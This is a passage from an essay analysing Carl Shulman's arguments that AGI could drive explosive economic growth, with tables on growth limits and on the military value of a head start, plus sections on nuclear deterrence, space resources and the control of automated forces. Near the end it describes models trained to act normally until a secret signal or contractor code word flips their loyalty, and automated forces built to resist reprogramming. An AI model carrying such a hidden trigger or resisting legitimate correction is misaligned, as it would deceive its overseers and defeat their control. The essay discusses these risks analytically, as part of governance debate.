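If Z is work that only people can do, the displaced workers can move into it. Moving everyone into 1% of the tasks puts 100 times as many people on each, which raises the limit 100-fold.

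| Share of economy that AI can't expand | r | Elasticity | Largest rise if workers stay put | Largest rise if all workers move in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | −1 | 0.5 | 100-fold | 10,000-fold |
| 1% | −2.3 | 0.3 | 7-fold | 720-fold |
| 1% | −4 | 0.2 | 3-fold | 316-fold |
| 10% | −1 | 0.5 | 10-fold | 100-fold |
| 10% | −2.3 | 0.3 | 2.7-fold | 27-fold |
| 10% | −4 | 0.2 | 1.8-fold | 18-fold |

These are illustrations, since nobody has measured r in an economy with AGI. They are also limits on the size of the economy, not on how fast it grows. Growth of 30% a year triples output in a little over four years, so even the threefold case allows a short burst of explosive growth.

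Shulman argued to 80,000 Hours that if a sector grew from 1% of the economy to 99% while everything else rose a thousandfold or more, people's consumption would have to rise a hundredfold or more. The formula gives the same result at r = −1. At r = −4, though, the sector accounts for 99% of spending once everything else has risen tenfold, when total output has only tripled. His argument is stronger when he asks what the fixed sector could be. There is only one original *Mona Lisa*, but very few people would choose an hour with it over a palace and a personal film industry. People also became hundreds of times richer after machines took over most farm work, despite the Baumol effect.

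Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour in the United States, which puts r between about −1.2 and −0.15. Most of the low limits in the table lie outside that range. But the estimates partly reflect firms' freedom to switch tasks from people to machines, so the elasticity between tasks could be lower.

### Weak links and the last tasks

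The most developed opposing model, from Jones and Tonetti's *Past Automation and Future A.I* (2026), uses an elasticity of 0.3. They treat production as a chain of tasks in which output depends on the weakest links. They calculate that infinitely productive software would add less than 1% to GDP, and that GDP would rise by less than a fifth if AI did the cognitive half of all paid work with infinite productivity.

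That last figure assumes that people who lose office jobs do no other work. If the displaced workers doubled the staff on the remaining human tasks, the same formula would give a rise of nearly 50%. This is close to what Shulman expects in the first phase, when AI directs former office workers in manual jobs. That rise is still far short of the tenfold rise in physical output that Davidson and Hadshar expected.

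Before forecasting long-run growth, Jones and Tonetti estimated how much automation had contributed to past growth. They concluded that if American firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, at least 87% of later productivity growth would have been lost. They forecast that if automation continues at its historical pace, growth will reach only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth will pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. In their model, income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless some tasks always need people.

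They estimated the historical pace by asking ChatGPT which tasks firms had automated and when, a method they call a "heroic measurement." In their main estimate for private business, machines improve at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at a given task. When they halve ChatGPT's automation rate, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Their numbers are also preliminary. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), written after a talk by Jones, reports 13% growth by 2040 in the fastest scenario but predicts at least 30%, because its author expects automation sooner.

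In this model, weak links slow growth only until machines can do every task. Growth then explodes, as Shulman says it would. Cunningham therefore reads the modest forecasts as a prediction that AGI is decades away, and asks why the forecasters are confident of that. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, also traces most of the disagreement to weak links. Jones and Tonetti expect machines to take over the remaining tasks gradually, as they have for decades. Shulman expects an AI that can learn any occupation, so the last tasks would be automated close together. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes work by Davidson and co-authors in which runaway growth is still possible despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

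### Nine objections and an even chance

In the review that Shulman recommends, Erdil and Besiroglu assess nine reasons why AI that can replace human workers might not produce explosive growth:

| Objection | Main reply | Chance that it prevents explosive growth |
|---|---|---|
| Governments restrict AI | The gains make lasting, worldwide limits hard to maintain | Unlikely |
| Land, energy or capital runs short | Energy use could rise about a thousandfold | Unlikely |
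| Automation takes decades | The last tasks remove the last bottlenecks, so growth comes late but fast | Unlikely |
| Unreliable AI needs human supervision | People would have to keep a large share of tasks | Unlikely |
| Research becomes too hard | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas | Very unlikely |
| Statistics miss the growth | Agencies' past errors have been small | Unlikely |
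| People prefer human service | Even if a quarter of tasks stay human, output could rise eightfold | Very unlikely |
| Earlier technologies didn't speed up growth | None of them let investors produce more labour | Very unlikely |
| Physics sets limits | Present output is far below them | Very unlikely |

Shulman cites the review to show that the objections depend on implausible numbers, but Erdil and Besiroglu reach a more cautious conclusion than he does. They think explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives, and that high confidence either way is unwarranted. Each of the nine objections has a small chance of being right, and those chances add up even though the objections overlap. The models also haven't been tested under conditions like these. Still, Erdil and Besiroglu call estimates below 20% unreasonably low, which would rule out the view of most economists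 in the survey if those economists had AGI in mind. The review isn't independent of Shulman, since he gave Erdil and Besiroglu feedback and Open Philanthropy, which he advised, supported the project.

### From scarce hands to unneeded hands

The weak-links model also has a consequence for wages, which is easy to overlook when the model is used as an objection. In the version where 3% of tasks always need people, Jones and Tonetti find that capital's share of income eventually falls to zero and workers receive everything. When machines can do every task, capital's share rises to 100%. Human labour would be extremely valuable while the tasks that need it hold back growth, but not once machines can do those tasks too.

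Shulman expects AI to complement human workers at first and replace them later. While chips are scarce, their owners will use them for the best-paid work, mostly management and technical jobs that earn $100 an hour or more, and people will do the manual work. Someone who can follow an AI's instructions may then be worth more than a skilled worker is today, because manual labor will be in short supply. As factories produce more robots, machines will take over the manual jobs too, starting with the better-paid ones. Employers will then have no reason to pay a person more than the machine costs.

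The economists in the survey expect a much milder change. Their median forecast under rapid progress is that 55% of American adults will be in the labour force in 2050, down from 62% in early 2026. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of the fall, about 10 million jobs, to AI.

Some people expect jobs to survive because customers will want a human. Shulman's example is the claim, which he thinks came from Tim Berners-Lee, that nobody will ever want a robot nanny. He answered that a robot nanny could be available day and night, teach as well as the best tutor alive, never lose its temper, handle a medical emergency and forget anything private. A human nanny would cost far more, and if incomes were roughly equal, parents would have to work about an hour for each hour of care they bought. Most wouldn't look after someone else's child all day to pay for worse care for their own, just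 as today's billionaires don't spend their fortunes hiring one another as waiters.

The argument about hours depends on equal incomes. If a few people owned most of the machines, they could hire human servants cheaply, and many people might need the work. People also value some services because a human performs them. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that people still pay to watch human chess players, long after computers surpassed them, and guess that 5 to 10% of present tasks are of this kind. Cunningham thinks the past 200 years are evidence against a strong preference for human service, since people gave up local tailors and musicians for factory clothes and recordings. He adds that such a preference affects workers' share of total income but doesn't stop the output of everything else from doubling.

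### Who would share the income

Shulman isn't worried that people without wages would be poor. Governments already redistribute a noticeable share of national output, and in some countries public spending is about half of output. If output rose a hundredfold and a government shared out 1% of it equally, everyone would receive today's average income. At 10%, they would receive ten times as much.

He also expects redistribution to do less economic harm than it does now. High taxes on wages and investment discourage people from working and investing, but a government that auctions land, minerals or permits to release heat discourages very little, because nobody needs an incentive to produce them. He told 80,000 Hours that if a typical person could either earn $500,000 a year by working or receive $100 million as a share of resource revenue, voters in a democracy would choose the revenue.

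The arithmetic is sound, but it leaves out who decides how the wealth is shared. Shulman noted that among oil states, Norway and Alaska share their revenue fairly broadly, while in others a small elite steals much of it. Rulers today have practical reasons to keep their people alive and productive, because they need soldiers, police and taxpayers. A dictator with robot police would need none of them. Shulman thought such regimes could go very badly, and that the right to emigrate might be their people's main protection. He wants countries and political parties to settle the terms in advance, while those who might lose power still have something to bargain with.

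Even in democracies, the policies Shulman relies on are not yet popular with economists. Karger and colleagues found that 72% of the economists they surveyed supported retraining workers for AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income. The general public supported both kinds of policy. Retraining makes sense if people move to other jobs, but it offers little to people whose work no longer has a market.

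### What statistics and markets can test

One objection to the idea that AI will transform growth is that computers might be expected to have raised it already, yet US growth averaged only 2.4% a year from 2021 to 2025. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) quotes Jones's observation that a desktop computer has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but its user is nowhere near that much more productive.

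Shulman explains this much as Jones does. Computers took over arithmetic and a few other tasks, and more arithmetic soon became worth very little. He estimates that doubling computing power has in the past raised the computer industry's revenue by about a fifth of a doubling, or 15%. At that rate, 100 million times as much computing power would raise revenue only about 40-fold. As AI learns to do more kinds of work, he expects the effect of each doubling of computing power to rise towards a full doubling of revenue or more. Until recently, computing power was also small compared with the brains it might replace. Ten million H100 chips a year, each roughly equal to one brain, add only about 0.1% to the eight billion brains already in the world.

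Both men would therefore predict slow growth before AGI, so observing it wouldn't favour either view. The revenue response, meaning the extra revenue from each doubling of computing power, is a better early test because it should rise before total output does. Measuring it requires figures for both revenue and computing power. TSMC's rapidly growing sales of AI chips show strong demand, but they don't measure this response. GDP growth can also mislead, because building data centres counts as output whether or not the AI inside them replaces any workers.

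On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, Patel suggested to Shulman that real interest rates should be higher if investors expected either an AI boom or a catastrophe, because people would want to borrow and spend now. Shulman accepted that market prices did not reflect his view. He expected rates to rise as investors noticed that capital could soon double quickly, but he expected the valuations of AI companies and chipmakers to rise first. In the 2010s he had helped identify companies that would benefit, including Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print chips. Those picks had beaten the market, though by far less than they would have if investors had come to share his view. He had money in the industry himself, but avoided investing in AI labs because of conflicts of interest.

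Neither share prices nor interest rates cleanly test the claim that AGI would cause explosive growth, because both depend on other things. An investor who believes the claim may still pay little for AI shares if AGI seems 40 years away or if competition seems likely to eliminate the profits. Interest rates can rise because of inflation and government borrowing as well as expected growth. A large rise in AI valuations would show that investors had moved towards Shulman's view, but that view could still be wrong.

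The forecasts provide a clearer test. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist expects US growth of about 3.3% a year in the second half of the 2020s. In Jones and Tonetti's fast scenario, growth passes 6% by 2030. Sustained growth above 6% would show that the economists had underestimated the effect of even partial automation. Growth near 2.5% would count against the fast scenario, but not against Shulman's central claim, which applies only once machines can do all the work.

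## Military power and the balance between states

A country that can double its industrial output in months can also double its output of weapons. Military strength now depends largely on how many people a country has and what they can do. Shulman argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours that once machines do the work, strength will depend on how much automated industry a country has, and ultimately on the energy and minerals it controls.

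Shulman expects better weapons as well as more of them. He thinks even a deliberately slowed expansion might fit a decade of ordinary technical progress into a year or less. Machines that need no human operator can also be smaller and far more numerous. A country one or two years behind might then be "no contest" for the leader, which could disable the other country's forces with few deaths on either side. Wiblin remarked that this would also weaken the moral case against attacking.

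Shulman's historical example is the 1991 Gulf War, when a US-led coalition used guided weapons against Iraq. He gave the ratio of casualties as "hundreds or 1,000 to 1". A year earlier, on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he had put it at about 100 to 1 for the opening battles of both Iraq wars. These offhand figures differ by up to a factor of ten. Even the lower one suggests that better technology can decide a conventional battle, which supports Shulman's point about quality. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the war is little evidence about industrial growth because the coalition did not win by suddenly outgrowing Iraq.

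Patel objected that the Taliban and the Viet Cong had beaten the United States with old weapons. Shulman replied that American forces could destroy any fixed position in those wars but couldn't suppress an insurgency within legal and ethical limits. He thought AI would be very good at suppressing one, because it could watch everyone through the cameras and microphones in their phones. His answer applies to a conqueror willing to use such surveillance.

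### How much a head start is worth

If the leader's industry doubles every T years while its rival's does not grow, a lead of L years multiplies the leader's relative strength by 2^(L/T). The same ratio holds if the rival starts L years later and grows equally fast, at least until the leader runs short of resources.

| Doubling time | Three-month lead | One-year lead | Two-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|
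| 1 month | 8-fold | 4,096-fold | 17 million-fold |
| 3 months | 2-fold | 16-fold | 256-fold |
| 1 year | 1.2-fold | 2-fold | 4-fold |
| 4 years | 1.04-fold | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |

Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the figure of 4,096, which assumes 12 doublings in a year. If automated industry doubles about once a year, as Binder estimates, a one-year lead gives a twofold advantage in quantity. During the first doubling of today's economy, which Binder expects to take about four years, the same lead gives a 19% advantage. An economy that doubles every year still grows at more than three times the threshold for explosive growth, so most of the economic conclusion still holds under the slower estimate. However, most of the military advantage that comes from quantity disappears.

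The table also starts both sides at the same size, whereas automated industry will start small. If it begins at 1% of the rival's total industry, it will reach 41 times the size of the rival's after a year of monthly doublings, but only 16% after a year of quarterly doublings. A large economy also could not double 12 times on Earth. A country that uses a quarter of the world's energy today would reach Shulman's ceiling after about 11 doublings, so the twelfth would have to happen in space.

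Rivals can shorten the lead by copying or stealing. Cutting it from a year to three months would reduce the leader's advantage from 4,096-fold to eightfold if doublings are monthly, and from twofold to 1.2-fold if they are yearly.

### Submarines, launchers and second strikes

Nuclear weapons make even a large advantage hard to use. In an 80,000 Hours interview with the security researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, one of them noted that states have struggled to impose their wishes on nuclear-armed rivals for fear of retaliation. That fear depends on second-strike capability, a country's ability to answer a nuclear attack with a devastating nuclear strike of its own. Lalwani says a first strike would be suicidal as long as both sides keep this capability.

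Shulman thinks automated industry could overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. A country with vastly more equipment might build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile and find the weapons its rival had hidden. According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, an attacker would have to simultaneously stop the victim from launching on warning and locate and destroy both its submarines and its mobile launchers. The difficulty of doing this would make an attacker hesitate, because even if the attack and the defences together eliminated 99% of 300 warheads, three would still get through.

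Building thousands of interceptors per missile would require industry to double many times, so this part of Shulman's argument is much weaker if industry doubles only once a year. But Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that AI might also find submarines by interpreting sensor data better, which depends more on software than on factories. A country could therefore endanger its rival's deterrent before its own industry had grown much.

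The danger could also arise before anyone has such a capability. Shanahan warns in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that a state could become less confident in its ability to retaliate if an adversary could reliably locate its submarines. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, less confident states seem more likely to use AI in ways that let a conflict escalate at machine speed. Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that the United States, China and Russia are already trying to upgrade their arsenals to close perceived gaps in deterrence. A government that expects to lose its deterrent next year has a reason to act while the deterrent still works. Wiblin suggested that a rival might regard rapid growth itself as almost a hostile act, and Shulman called this fear one of the biggest obstacles to agreement on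 AI.

### Outgrowing rivals without fighting them

A leading country might outgrow the rest of the world without attacking anyone. Davidson considers this possibility in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), leaving aside whether other countries would use force to prevent it. Under ordinary exponential growth, countries that grow at the same rate keep their shares of world output. Davidson expects growth after AGI to accelerate as an economy gets larger, because more output pays for more AI workers. In symbols, Y(t) = Y₀/(1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is starting output and k is a constant, so the growth rate is proportional to output.

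If two blocs that don't trade with each other start with 60% and 40% of world output, the smaller grows only two and a half times while the larger grows tenfold. The larger bloc's share is then 86%, and it passes 99% when the bloc has grown about 200-fold. This divergence depends on accelerating growth. In Binder's main calculation, which holds technology fixed, two equally automated economies would grow at the same rate and their shares would not change.

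The leader also needs to start with more than half of world output, because otherwise other countries could trade among themselves and outgrow it. The United States has about a quarter. Davidson notes that Britain's share rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

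Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection. The leader has to discover each technology, but others can copy it by buying a robot and taking it apart. AI companies would also want to sell their services abroad, because most of the world's factories and workers are there. An American AI might teach German workers to build advanced robots in German factories, and those robots would then build more there. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made its own companies rich. Davidson thinks a US-led alliance might block sales to authoritarian states by extending its controls on chip exports, or a small group might block sales after seizing power. Forethought gives no firm answer on whether copying would keep the leader below 90% of world output.

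A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* expected copying to slow down once AI systems do all the research, because no human would know the secrets and no human spy could join the team. The commenter thought even a small nation with a long enough head start could then outgrow everyone else, provided the rest of the world neither attacked it nor imposed a very strong trade embargo. That condition would be hard to meet, because other countries could see what was happening.

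### Claims to the sea and to space

Growth on Earth eventually stops, which gives countries that are behind a chance to catch up. Shulman told 80,000 Hours that a leader could prevent this by taking resources nobody owns. Most of the sunlight that reaches Earth falls on the oceans and Antarctica, and the rest of the solar system has about two billion times as much energy and capacity to shed heat as Earth. If one country's machines had already occupied the Moon and the asteroids, other countries could never match its industry, even with equal technology.

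Davidson separates two versions of this claim. In the first, each country takes space resources in proportion to its output, so a country with 60% of output gets 60% of space, and its temporary lead becomes permanent but doesn't grow. In the second, the first country to arrive takes nearly everything, but it would need some way to keep the others out. Forethought leaves open whether it would have one.

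Shulman said that the Outer Space Treaty makes space "the common heritage of all mankind". But Article I of the 1967 treaty calls the exploration and use of space "the province of all mankind" and leaves every state free to take part. "Common heritage of mankind" appears instead in the "Principles Governing the Area" section of the United Nations Law of the Sea Convention, where it applies to the deep seabed and its minerals. An international authority acts for mankind there, and no state or company may appropriate any part of the seabed.

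The slip matters less than it might seem, because Article II of the space treaty also forbids national appropriation, including "by means of use or occupation". A country that filled the asteroids with robots and treated the asteroids as its own would break the treaty even without invading anyone. But it would keep ownership of its machines under Article VIII, and the treaty has no explicit rule about who owns what they dig up. Any party can also withdraw on one year's notice, during which monthly doublings would produce 4,096-fold growth.

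The law of the sea has a similar gap. States cannot claim sovereignty over the high seas but are free to use them, and the rules on common heritage apply to the seabed, not the sunlight above it. A country could cover large areas of ocean with floating solar panels without formally claiming any of it.

### Whether societies would slow it down

Wiblin suggested that people would choose to slow growth after a few doublings of the economy, because they would be rich and frightened, with a lot to lose, and people tend to want more safety as they get richer. Shulman agreed that full speed would be reckless. He compared it to fitting the whole industrial revolution into one term of office, as if a prime minister elected in 1800 were still in charge today. He would accept the economy doubling every year instead of every month. By the formula above, a one-year lead would then be a twofold advantage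 instead of a 4,096-fold one, so slower growth would also make the balance between states safer.

Shulman doubted that ordinary regulation could hold back an automated economy. People often cite nuclear power and genetically modified crops as useful technologies that governments held back, but he told 80,000 Hours that neither decided which state prevailed. France built many reactors, but it couldn't export cheap electricity to the whole world, and no country lost the Cold War for lack of civilian nuclear power. He thought nuclear weapons were a better comparison, since the major powers either built them or relied on an ally that had. With an automated economy, a single permissive country could capture most of the gains. If the United States refused to allow the construction of automated industry, the United Arab Emirates could accept it and multiply its income a hundredfold.

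One country that permits rapid AI-driven growth is enough only if other countries let it get started. A small state would need imported chips and machinery, and the United States and its partners already restrict exports of advanced chips. Shulman's stronger claim is that only an agreement among the great powers could hold growth back for long, because each would otherwise fear being overtaken. He didn't estimate the probability of such an agreement and said he was happy to argue about whether it was 10% or 90%. He objected only to people who treat local opposition to new housing as proof that states would give up another industrial revolution.

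For similar reasons, he didn't support the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in AI development. He told 80,000 Hours in the second part of the interview that a pause is most useful when AI is about to automate AI research, because having six months instead of two at that point could make an enormous difference to safety. An early voluntary pause, he said, would make the most careful companies lose their lead and might use up the political will for a later one. He would most like a binding international deal to control the pace when AI is about to automate AI research. Failing that, he would prefer a race between large blocs in which the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or 12 months on safety. He thought a close race between companies would be worst.

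Because such a deal would take years to set up, Shulman supported measures that prepare for a later slowdown without causing one now, such as the 2023 US executive order that required companies to report on the training of powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

### Deals before anyone leads

Shulman thinks the great powers could reach a deal because each would dislike being helpless more than it would enjoy being dominant. As an illustration, two blocs might value dominance at +1, helplessness at −3 and a shared outcome at 0. If each has an even chance of winning, racing has an expected value of −1 for both, so both should prefer to share. Once one bloc is more than 75% sure of winning, racing is worth more to it than the deal, which is why Shulman wants commitments while the winner is still uncertain.

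Shulman gave 80,000 Hours the example of the Netherlands. Dutch machines print the most advanced chips, and American export controls depend on Dutch cooperation, but American companies build the leading models. He said Dutch politicians should therefore ask now, perhaps by treaty, for a share of the benefits and a promise that the United States won't seize the oceans or space or use AI to interfere in Dutch elections. They should also develop enough AI expertise of their own to check how the American models behave, and have staff in the data centres.

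Wiblin asked what would stop the Americans from swapping in a different model later. Shulman said that nobody can yet reliably verify an AI's loyalties. Developers can train a model to behave normally until it receives a secret signal, and intelligence agencies can't find every hidden flaw even in ordinary software. He suggested that countries could write the code and choose the training data together. If that failed, they could agree on a simple recipe and each train their own copy, though several governments would then hold a system that could help make weapons of mass destruction. In the second part of the 80,000 Hours interview, he added that a country with weaker AI might use it to cross-examine a stronger model it didn't trust, since checking an argument can be easier than finding one.

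These methods would help most when both sides have similar technology. Early on, the country that is behind can't judge what it is shown, and the leader won't want to hand over the model that gives it bargaining power. Shulman called these the really hard cases. For now, the Dutch have a better guarantee because the United States needs their chipmaking machines, but AI could weaken that guarantee by helping others build their own.

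### Who commands automated forces

The same concentration of power could happen inside a country. A dictator with robot police could rule without the public's help, and an elected leader could use automated forces to overthrow a democracy, with no soldiers to refuse. Wiblin observed that human control of weapons offers no protection if all the machines obey one general.

Shulman wants automated forces to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers must, and to resist anyone who tries to reprogram them illegally. This requires deciding in advance what counts as illegal. He noted that in several Latin American crises, the president and the congress each claimed authority and the army chose between them. He told 80,000 Hours that a large supermajority, including opposition parties, should approve the rules for automated forces, that all sides should be able to audit them, and that courts should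 be able to rule on violations quickly. Resistance to reprogramming is the hardest part, because a machine that fights off a usurper could also fight off a legitimate government trying to correct a fault. Shulman accepts that the scheme depends on first finding a way to make AI reliably do what its designers intend.

Governments would face a threat from companies too. Shulman warned that a contractor could build a code word into the US military's AI that would make it work for the contractor. Davidson considered whether a company could outgrow the rest of the world, starting with $1 trillion of machinery against about $400 trillion elsewhere. The company would overtake everyone else in nine months if its machinery doubled every month, but it would need almost nine years if it doubled every year, which would give a government ample time to intervene. Forethought calls a company outgrowing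 the world plausible but unlikely.

Shulman also proposed holding elections more often while technology is changing rapidly, so that no government could use a single term to entrench itself. Wiblin pointed out that the United States would probably have to amend its constitution to allow this. Shulman agreed that such reforms would take a lot of foresight and meet strong resistance, and said this was a reason to start thinking about them early.
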